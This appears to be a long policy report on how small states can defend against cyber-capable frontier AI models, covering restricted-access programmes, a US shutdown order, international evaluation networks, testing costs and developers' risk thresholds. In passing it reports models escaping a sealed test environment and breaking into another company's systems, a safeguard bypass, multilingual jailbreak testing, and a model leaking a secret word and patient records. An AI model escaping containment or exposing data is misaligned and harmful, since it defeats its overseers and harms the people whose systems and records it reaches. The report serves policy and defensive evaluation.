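Google used a rival's model through Glasswing from the first day. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for only two weeks. Such a short restriction gives a state with no influence over any developer the most access and the least time to prepare.

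### The developers' case for restriction

A model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. In late May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such misuse. It expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and some might release them without safeguards. Early access would give the makers of widely used software time to fix flaws, which would benefit everyone. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, a comment on the launch, the independent developer Willison (2026) called the restriction necessary.

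Some evidence suggests that restriction worked while it lasted. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, although it can see only what happens on its own service.

Critics object that early access gives participants time to prepare that countries outside the scheme don't get. Tuhu Nugraha argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* that poorer countries have to manage risks that others tested and defined without them, and wants those countries to build a shared early-warning system for sectors such as banking and energy. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so his remark is partly salesmanship.

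The case for restricting access to the model is persuasive, but the case for restricting warnings is much weaker. A developer could tell national CERTs that an urgent patch for a widely used program was coming, without giving them the model or any details of the flaw. Britain's NCSC did something similar for PHP. The collapse of the PHP embargo suggests that 145 national teams would struggle to keep a secret, so the notice would have to be short and give few details. It would still let a two-person team cancel leave so that both were available when the patch came out.

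### Flaws found and flaws repaired

In the first weeks, members found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not report how many of the flaws members found had been fixed in total.

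Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself and which governments everywhere use. Anthropic's public dashboard counts all the flaws, whatever their severity, that the company has reported to the volunteers and companies who maintain the programs. Openwall (2026), an open-source security group, preserved the dashboard's May figures, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

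| Date | Flaws reported | Projects affected | Known to be repaired | Not known to be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 (6%) | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 (12%) | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the number of open flaws tripled. Some of the open flaws are new, so their maintainers have had little time to fix them, but that can't explain all of the backlog. Even if every repair had gone to one of the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of them (about 60%) would have had no known repair more than five months later.

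The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some reports are wrong. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. The security firm VulnCheck examined one set of findings that included three false alarms, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability.

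Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low repair rate suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check. Anthropic has a fair reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret. It attributes the low rate to a shortage of people to make the repairs, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Its own figures support that explanation. Companies using the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7 repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, because they had paid staff to repair them.

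Most of Anthropic's help has been free use of its models. In August it added $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits help a maintainer write a patch faster, but someone still has to test the patch and take responsibility for it. A donor that wants to protect poorer governments might achieve more by paying the people who maintain the software those governments use than by buying the governments access to a model.

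Delay matters most to countries outside the programme. Anthropic publishes details of flaws when its disclosure period ends, usually after 90 days, so attackers could learn of some flaws before a patch exists. Patches can bring large benefits. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let criminals set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, but phones that no longer get updates may still have it.

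### The directive of June 2026

In early June Anthropic released Fable 5 for the general public, with safeguards that also blocked some legitimate security work, and Mythos 5 for approved users. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched both models off for everyone that day.

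The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. This is only the company's account. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States had never before enforced export controls (limits on what may go abroad) against the use of a running model.

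The shutdown is the closest thing to a natural experiment in dependence on foreign AI, because users differed in which access they lost and when they regained it.

| Users | What they lost | When they got it back |
|---|---|---|
| General public, including Americans | Fable 5 | 1 July, after 19 days |
| More than 100 approved American organisations | Mythos 5 | Permission on 26 June, after 14 days |
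| Some existing Glasswing members | Nothing, since they kept Mythos Preview | Not applicable |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Its promised place in Glasswing | Confirmed on 10 September, about three months later |
| Users of Anthropic's other models | Nothing | Not applicable |

*US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) is the source of the figure for American organisations. Some American members of Glasswing did not depend on that permission. Techzine reported that the industrial security firm Dragos still had access to Mythos Preview when ENISA heard that it could no longer join Glasswing.

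ENISA's case is the most useful one for other governments. Anthropic told the Commission around the end of May that the agency would get a place, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the US government had lifted its controls on both models, but ENISA waited ten more weeks. By the time it could test Mythos 5, version 5.1 already existed, and Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that ENISA still had no access to it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A single small state would probably have needed longer than an agency that serves 27 countries.

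The shutdown alarmed governments that had thought of themselves as partners. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described European fears of an American "kill switch". French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

The episode doesn't show how much the loss of a model weakens a country's defences. Nineteen days is too short for missed code scans to lead to more break-ins, and users could fall back on Anthropic's other models. Most low-capacity states had no access to lose, but they were exposed indirectly through foreign suppliers that used the models. A ministry could ask each supplier which AI models its service depends on and what it would do if one became unavailable.

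A future ban might last longer. In June the American public also lost access to Fable 5, which put pressure on Washington to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a government could cut off only foreigners, and few American voters would notice.

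### Gorsky's two locks

Gorsky presented his paper in Addis Ababa on 24 and 25 June, while Mythos 5 was still switched off. He argues that Africa is shut out twice, because developers admit no African organisation to their restricted programmes and also exclude the Chinese firms that supply much of the continent's network equipment. The second exclusion is the weaker barrier, since those firms can use Chinese models instead.

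Gorsky wrongly places the start of the Mythos programme in autumn 2025, about half a year before its actual launch on 7 April 2026. The mistake matters because his plan depends on Anthropic's forecast that similar models would spread within six to twelve months. Counted from autumn 2025, that period would have run from about spring to autumn 2026, so it would already have begun when he spoke. Anthropic made the forecast on 2 June 2026, so the period actually runs from December 2026 to June 2027. Some abilities spread sooner, since GLM-5.3 was already turning Firefox fixes into exploits by October 2026.

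Gorsky also counts ENISA among the members, although it had lost its place before the conference began. He writes that no decision by an African government could secure access from the developers. That was reasonable in June, but an African CERT has been able to apply since October.

His reasoning about time still holds, because a national AI laboratory would take years to build and the threat will arrive within months. Africa has 18% of the world's people and under 1% of its data-centre capacity, and Ethiopia's power stations together produce less than OpenAI's planned Stargate data centres would use. He therefore wants African states to borrow capacity by joining existing arrangements for sharing threat intelligence, adopting safety rules that European institutions have already written, and negotiating partnerships with the developers.

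Sharing intelligence is the most useful of the three, because Operation Serengeti has already shown that African police can act together within months, though mainly against fraud. Borrowing rules saves officials drafting time but doesn't fix vulnerable systems. Negotiation may now matter less than applying through Anthropic's form, at least for defensive work. All three also need people at home who can use what they provide, and Gorsky's own workforce figures show there are few.

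He adds that African states have something to trade because they see kinds of fraud that developers can't study from outside. Mobile-money services on the continent handle about $1.4 trillion a year, and criminals use forged documents and faked faces to get past their identity checks. Records of those attempts would be valuable to a developer. A government should remove customers' names before sharing them and ask for something specific in return, such as access for its CERT.

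### Which protections a small state could afford

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that states without frontier developers protect themselves in layers, so that losing one model weakens their defences without removing them. They give rough costs for some of the layers, and the last column of the table compares these with what a low-capacity state can usually spend.

| Layer | Their estimate of cost | Prospects for a low-capacity state |
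|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign models | None given | Poor alone, better in a group |
| Running models on computers at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Out of reach for most |
| Adapting an open-weight model to local languages | Under $10 million per model | Possible with a donor, or with neighbours who share a language |
| Testing models and training specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Possible only as part of a group |
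| Basic security | None given | Affordable, and necessary in any case |

The United States gave Costa Rica $25 million, which would barely cover the cheapest way to run models domestically. Costa Rica spent most of it on a monitoring centre, which was a better use of the money. Regional pooling would cost each state less. Ten states sharing a $50 million computing centre would pay $5 million each, but they would have to agree on who hosts it, and the host could cut the others off.

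Access guarantees cost little money but require bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. A small state has little to offer in exchange, so it would do better to negotiate through a regional body. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly practising the switch to a fallback.

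Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is cheap. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fit on a single hard disk. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing such files within the country because governments could also restrict where people download them. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese models. The files are not much use without processors to run the model, but a state could rent those later.

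Any state that obtains a strong model has to control what the model can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company believed was sealed. They found a previously unknown flaw, obtained login details and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This happened even though OpenAI had far more specialists than any small ministry. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that containment should be a core skill of national cybersecurity, and most of it is ordinary practice: separate networks, narrow permissions, access that staff can revoke quickly, and logs that they read.

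Satellite navigation is a somewhat encouraging precedent for small states. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Small states paid for none of this, but their phones can now use several of those systems. If Chinese and American developers keep releasing competing open-weight models, a poor government could be similarly protected against losing access to one country's models without building its own, though its attackers would get the same models on the same day.

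## Who takes part in testing frontier models

A government that can't use a restricted AI model can still learn what the model does if someone it trusts has tested the model and published the results. The main international body for this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting all 27 EU countries, the Network covers 35 of the UN's 193 member states, and most low-capacity states are outside it.

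### Ten members and a new name

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to set up the Network, and they launched it in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and technical tools with countries in every region and at every level of development.

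Just before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies with no procedure for deciding who could join. The official announcement had listed ten "initial" members, which suggested that more would follow, but AISI listed the same ten in July 2026.

The members met in San Diego in December 2025, adopted the present name and chose Britain as coordinator. According to the British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), the change reflected a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The release covers public trust in AI and AI adoption, but not inclusion.

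UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some principles that the members had agreed on by February 2026. Evaluators should state why they are running a test, describe their methods so that others can repeat the test, and give the uncertainty in their results. They should also consider how a model behaves in different languages, and write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow. Officials who don't run tests themselves can use the same principles when reading test results.

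The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first full guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document covers tests in which a program, often another language model, marks the answers. It warns evaluators about tests that have become too easy to separate strong models, and about models that saw the questions during training. It also tells them to compare a sample of the automatic marks with human ones.

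The guidance is less useful for judging cyber threats because it leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a human. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, the skill a small government needs most. It advises choosing the number of questions and attempts to fit the budget, but doesn't specify whether a cheaper, cut-down version of a test counts as good practice. The members plan to work on agents next.

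### Kenya's team

Kenya is the only African member of the AI safety network. Its Special Envoy on Technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the launch, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Thigo had already served on the UN's 39-member advisory body on AI, where he was one of six Africans, InterMEDIA reported. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun et al., 2025) noted that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute at the time. This suggests that Kenya won its seat through diplomacy and not because it already had a testing laboratory.

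It is hard to tell which part of the Kenyan government does the testing. The Network's report on its joint test of AI agents credits the Kiswahili chapter to "Kenya AISI" and names no ministry or agency. The report's list of about 70 contributors seems to be grouped by country, and four of them appear to be the Kenyan team. The same four names are on the list for an earlier test. Two of them, Stephanie Kasaon and Michael Michie, also contributed to *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026), which lists their employers as technology organisations outside government.

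Other members also bring in outside researchers, though Australia had more of them to call on. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists about 14 people, including researchers from the national science agency, a university and several private organisations.

Neither joint report gives a budget for Kenya's part. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of the country's whole AI strategy at roughly $1.2 billion, but that would also pay for things like data centres and broadband, and the funding was unsettled. By comparison, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI in 2023, and Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. Those were starting sums, so current spending may differ.

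Kenya may build an AI safety institution later. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy* (2025) includes plans for AI risk and safety frameworks, and for a task force on AI threats inside a proposed national cybersecurity operations centre. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, interprets the strategy as potentially allowing for a national AI risk and safety institute. A 2026 bill would create an AI Commissioner, according to EY (2026). A commissioner could order companies to hand over test results, but would still need staff able to interpret them.

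### The joint tests

Kenya took part in the Network's second and third joint tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which had separate parts on fraud and hacking.

| | Safeguards in ten languages | Agents: fraud and data leaks | Agents: hacking |
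|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | Singapore | Britain |
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | One closed, one open-weight | Two open-weight |
| Who ran them | Singapore, with repeat runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, the EU and Australia |
| Kenya's part | Kiswahili | Ten fraud tasks, and Kiswahili | Helping to analyse the results |

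Companies made the models, a few members supplied most of the computing, and the wider group supplied languages. For example, Canada covered Cantonese and Farsi, and Singapore added Hindi for the agents. The United States, where most of the strongest closed models come from, is not among the nine participants in either test, although the hacking part used code from its testing centre, CAISI. This work came before the restricted-access programmes of 2026, so Kenya did not get to test a model like Mythos Preview.

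For the language test, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts that asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or tried to talk the model out of its rules. People who spoke each language judged the answers. On average they accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Results in most languages were only slightly worse than in English. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to talk the models out of their rules, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Kiswahili. One model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

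The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some Kiswahili categories. A ministry choosing between them would therefore learn more from a small Kiswahili test of both than from their English scores.

The fraud test had 156 tasks in each language and used agents that could call simulated tools, such as an email program. Kenya wrote ten tasks on phishing and impersonation, and the set included references to M-Pesa, the mobile-money service most Kenyans know. The table shows how often the agents refused outright when a user asked them to commit fraud. It excludes tasks in which the user was innocent.

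| Requests to commit fraud (64 tasks) | Refused in English | Refused in Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed model | 58% | 39% |
| Smaller, open-weight model | 44% | 19% |

Both models did worse in Kiswahili, the closed model by 12 tasks and the open-weight one by 16. The exact gaps are unreliable because different people marked the two languages and Singapore ran each task only once. In another task, the closed model shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

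An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails can also look safer than it is. Canada's testers found that agents often began a harmful task in Farsi and then could not use the tools. They expected the agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as they got better at the language.

Kiswahili speakers were essential to the marking. The two language models used as automatic markers gave different marks from the human markers on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks. In the earlier test, the automatic marker did not classify an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

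In the hacking part, Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 capture-the-flag challenges, with ten attempts at each. They then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and rewording the instructions made no clear difference. The choice of challenge set mattered most. Both models were fairly weak, so the budget finding may not hold for models that can now move through whole networks.

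Problems with the test machines caused some failures. A search of the records found signs of these problems, such as a missing file, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have underrated both models.

Readers of such reports also have to check the summaries. In the analysis, Model E got worse when the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, and Model F did not. The list of key findings swaps the two models. An official with no laboratory could catch that mistake by reading the whole document.

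### What a small cyber test would cost

Testing five open-weight models on a simulated company network, with ten attempts each, would cost a government about £3,250, based on the British figure of about £65 an attempt from early 2026. Open-weight models may cost less than that, since AISI paid about $46 for a full run with GLM-5.2.

The attempts are cheap because a program does the work and the government pays only for computing. People have to do nearly everything else. In the table below, the five months for building the range is the time AISI spent on Zero Energy, but the staffing and pay figures are invented.

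| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final attempts | Five models, ten attempts each, £65 an attempt | £3,250 |
| Practice attempts | Seven earlier set-ups for each model, at the same price | £22,750 |
| Testers | Two people for three months at £5,000 a month | £30,000 |
| Building the range | Five people for five months at £5,000 a month | £125,000 |
| Total | | £181,000 |

The final attempts account for less than 2% of the total. A real range would probably cost more, because AISI also had help from a security company and the NCSC. In some countries, taking five specialists away for five months would leave the national CERT with no staff.

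Testers use the practice attempts to draw out a model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. A model may fail because its instructions are confusing, it lacks a tool, or it runs out of budget. Testers must find and fix these problems before concluding that the model can't do the task. A government that skipped this step would save about £50,000 but might wrongly conclude that its networks were safe.

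Running thirty attempts per model instead of ten would be a cheap improvement, adding £6,500. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one in 18 tests, but would be very unlikely to fail all thirty.

Running the models locally would cost much more than renting them. Ireri and colleagues estimate that a second-hand cluster for the largest models would cost $40,000 to $300,000 or more. They also estimate that 50 million output tokens from a closed model, at $10 per million, could cost $6,000 a month. The correct total at that price is $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, so paid access is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests.

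Getting permission is the harder problem with closed models. Testing institutes get early or unrestricted versions through voluntary agreements with developers. A government that paid for public access would test the model with its safeguards on. Developers have little commercial reason to negotiate a similar agreement with a country of a few million people.

Public tests are a cheaper way to start. AISI's Inspect software and the 119 challenges from the joint test are free. At GLM-5.2's price, ten attempts at each challenge with five models would cost at most about $6,800. The exercise would be good training for staff, but strong models now do well on such challenges, so the results would be poor evidence about new threats.

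### Deciding whether to test at all

The French institute advises settling first which decision a result will inform, and following that advice rules out many tests. Suppose a national CERT is deciding whether to tell hospitals to close remote-login services reachable from the internet. It should tell them to close them whether the newest open-weight model finishes a cyber range in one of ten attempts or in seven, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

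A central bank should not let a mobile-money company use an AI agent for customer service if the agent helps thieves who write in the local language. Nobody abroad is likely to have checked this. The bank could write 50 fraudulent requests based on real complaints and have two speakers of the language mark every answer. At five minutes an answer, the marking would take a little over eight hours in total.

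If the agent helped with ten of the 50, the bank could stop testing and refuse permission. If it helped with none, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, so the bank might pay for a larger test before millions of customers used the agent. The French institute also wants evaluators to state such limits in their reports, so here they would write that 50 requests can't rule out a rare failure.

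### Other networks and the United Nations

In February 2026, research groups from India, Africa and Brazil, among others, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI (also called the Global South AI Safety Research Network) at a summit in New Delhi. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society groups could see problems that laboratories miss.

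The new network announced five projects for its first year: benchmarks in several languages, a classification of harms to women, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and a study of AI tools for doctors. None of them covers hacking, though the purchasing guidelines could help with cyber defence if they required suppliers to hand over their test results.

India has planned its own AI safety institute since January 2025 but is not one of the Network's ten members. Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's AI programme, said at the launch that only some institutions had the expertise, such as a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. India therefore faces some of the same shortages as smaller countries, though it has far more engineers.

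Balaraman Ravindran, who heads that centre, pointed out that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time and asked them to coordinate. A lack of coordination would burden a small country most, because the same two or three people would have to attend every network's meetings.

Adan and colleagues thought that an institute in every country might waste resources, and that regional institutes could represent many countries at once. Germany and Italy already take part in the Network only through the EU. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) proposes an institute under the African Union. Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, writes that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to test imported frontier models. The University of Cape Town already hosts an African hub on AI safety, with Canadian and British funding, according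 to the Global Center on AI Governance.

The UN has created two bodies with much wider membership, but neither tests models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it.

At the first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. The panel's early findings included a case in which machine translation rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Orembo called the meeting successful but thought the many competing agendas limited what it could do.

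In the same week, a UN-supported network of AI training centres started work with a Kenyan university among its founders, according to the university itself (JKUAT, 2026). Training may help a country with few specialists more than a vote in Geneva would.

### Which evidence a country has to produce itself

Orembo argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce safety evidence from African conditions, and distinguishes what a model can do from what happens once someone uses it. A model may pass every frontier test and still do harm when a lender uses it to score people without formal jobs, or when a welfare office uses it without offering a way to appeal. Courts and regulators might correct such mistakes in one country but not in another.

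Ireri and colleagues make a similar argument about the most serious risks. Developers define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That much damage would exceed the GDP of most African countries, so a cyberattack could ruin a small state without coming near the threshold. Ireri and colleagues propose counting economic damage of 5% of a country's GDP as severe.

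Others would reply that a model's hacking ability is the same everywhere. A ministry in Lilongwe runs the same Windows as one in London, so a model that can take over a Windows network in a British test can do it in Malawi. Ireri and colleagues partly support this. They examined whether Africa would produce its own forms of misalignment, meaning AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend, and concluded that Africa would more probably expose failures that exist everywhere.

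Both views are right about different tests. The table sorts some of the questions a government might ask.

| Question | Does the answer depend on the country? | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model cross an ordinary company network? | Very little | Published results from AISI or CAISI |
| Can it break software or equipment that few rich countries use? | Yes | A regional institute, or the supplier |
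| Will it help a fraudster who writes in Kiswahili? | Yes | Local speakers |
| What could an attacker reach here? | Almost entirely | The government's own list of systems |

The case for relying on foreign results is weakest in the second row. AISI's ranges simulate company networks, while much of Africa's mobile equipment comes from Huawei and many ministries run software written by a local contractor. A strong model would probably find flaws in these systems too, but nobody can tell how quickly from its results on a British range.

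A state that relies on foreign institutes' test results also depends on what they choose to publish, and for Zero Energy they have so far published results only for OpenAI's models. Adan and colleagues warned that governments might not share cyber results with every member, because the results touch on national security, and that developers might be less willing to allow tests if the findings were widely shared. They suggested keeping methods for the most sensitive tests among countries that already share intelligence. Kenya could therefore be a full member and still see little more of the cyber work than the public does.

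The public part of the test results is enough for most defensive decisions, because a ministry doesn't need the prompts or the exploit code. A government that distrusts British and American testers could compare their findings with those of another country's institute, or pay to run a public test on the same open-weight models.

An African Union institute would therefore do better to leave ordinary company networks to AISI and spend its money on fraud, local languages and the equipment its members run. Even that is a large job, since Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and the Masakhane African Language Hub works on 50, as its representative Chenai Chair said at the New Delhi launch. The institute could start with the languages mobile-money companies already use with customers, because criminals are using those too.

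## What frontier AI rules assume about national capacity

A government that can't test frontier models may still get some protection from the rules their developers follow. Some of these rules are voluntary safety frameworks that developers wrote themselves. Others come from the EU, California, the White House and a French-backed declaration called the Paris Call. All of them leave work for national governments, such as reading a test report, acting on a warning or preparing while a model is on hold. The rules mostly assume that governments can do this work.

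### The developers' cyber thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling its most capable models. The company names dangerous abilities, tests new models for them, and adds safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum also called cyber thresholds difficult to set and evaluate, and three of the largest developers have handled them quite differently.

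The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Document | Level | What the model can do | Does it depend on well-defended targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High | Automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | By one route, not by the other |
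| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Yes, by both routes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tier 1 | Match public resources, or give real technical help with known methods of attack | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers 2 and 3 | Nearly the same as High and Critical | As above |
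| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No, it depends on the amount of harm |
| Anthropic | None for cyber among its four thresholds | The four cover chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | Not applicable |

A hardened system is one whose owner has closed unneeded services, installed updates and limited what each user can do. If a threshold counts only attacks on such systems, a model that can break into a ministry's neglected network but not a large bank's stays below it, and the developer's framework does not require it to add safeguards. OpenAI's Critical level works this way. Its High level does so only partly, because a model can also reach it by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, whoever runs the software.

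Anthropic assesses cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which rates models by tier and meets the requirements of a Californian law. Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, which are far more severe than a break-in at one country's tax authority.

The threshold for harm also matters. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the one that Ireri and colleagues objected to, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal framework sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even so, the 2022 attacks on Costa Rica would pass $1 billion only on the highest estimate of the losses, and Vanuatu's economy produces little more than that in a year.

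These definitions classify models by the worst harm they could do anywhere, so a high bar can still cover models that could harm Vanuatu. A model able to shut down a small government could probably also shut down a poorly run hospital chain in a rich country. But losses confined to one small economy would rarely meet the bar by themselves.

### Whether weak targets are exposed first

The attacker who broke into Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first deployed a model that it treated as High in February 2026, so GPT-4.1 was below that threshold. GPT-4.1 may have contributed little, since Claude found the flaws that the attacker exploited, but none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's present policy would have covered Claude's part either.

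OpenAI does not seem to have applied its High level late. It rated a model High about two months before a model first completed AISI's undefended company network, The Last Ones, in April. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out, which partly makes up for the wording about hardened targets.

OpenAI did not rate a model Critical until 1 September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. AISI's Zero Energy results fit that rating, since Astra succeeded there and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. But by then, models had been able to take over the weaker range for about five months.

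A weakly defended state is exposed before models reach the highest threshold, and in Mexico an attacker succeeded before they reached even the lower one. One case doesn't show how often this happens, particularly as a person was steering the models, but it does show that officials can't assume a model below the threshold is harmless to their networks.

Developers could fix this fairly easily. Google DeepMind's framework has a lower level for chemical and biological weapons, covering harm that is significant but not severe, and the company has left open the possibility of adding such levels for other risks. Developers could base a lower level for cyberattacks on whether a model can cross an ordinary network that nobody is watching. AISI already runs that test, so developers would need only to report the result and its date.

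None of the cyber thresholds covers ordinary fraud. OpenAI puts election interference and influence operations under "harmful manipulation", and thinks monitoring after release suits these risks better than testing before it. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulation in high-stakes situations. A model that writes flawless scam messages in Kiswahili could stay below all of these thresholds.

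### Who tests, who gets the warning and how soon

Four of the newer sets of rules come from governments or are aimed at them.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires each developer to define its own risk tiers, so there is no common cyber threshold. METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, based a template for developers' safety frameworks mainly on this chapter. The template lists cyber offence as one of the four main kinds of risk.

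On 29 September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence set out voluntary commitments for American companies. Reuters' December article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names six companies that agreed to dates for carrying them out: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

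Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislative proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also from November. They are one developer's ideas and have no legal force.

| Rules | Who tests the model | Who hears about a danger | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google, with outsiders where it sees fit | "Appropriate government authorities", if a risk to public safety is material and unmitigated | None |
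| EU code | The developer, usually with independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its kind |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The developer | California's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
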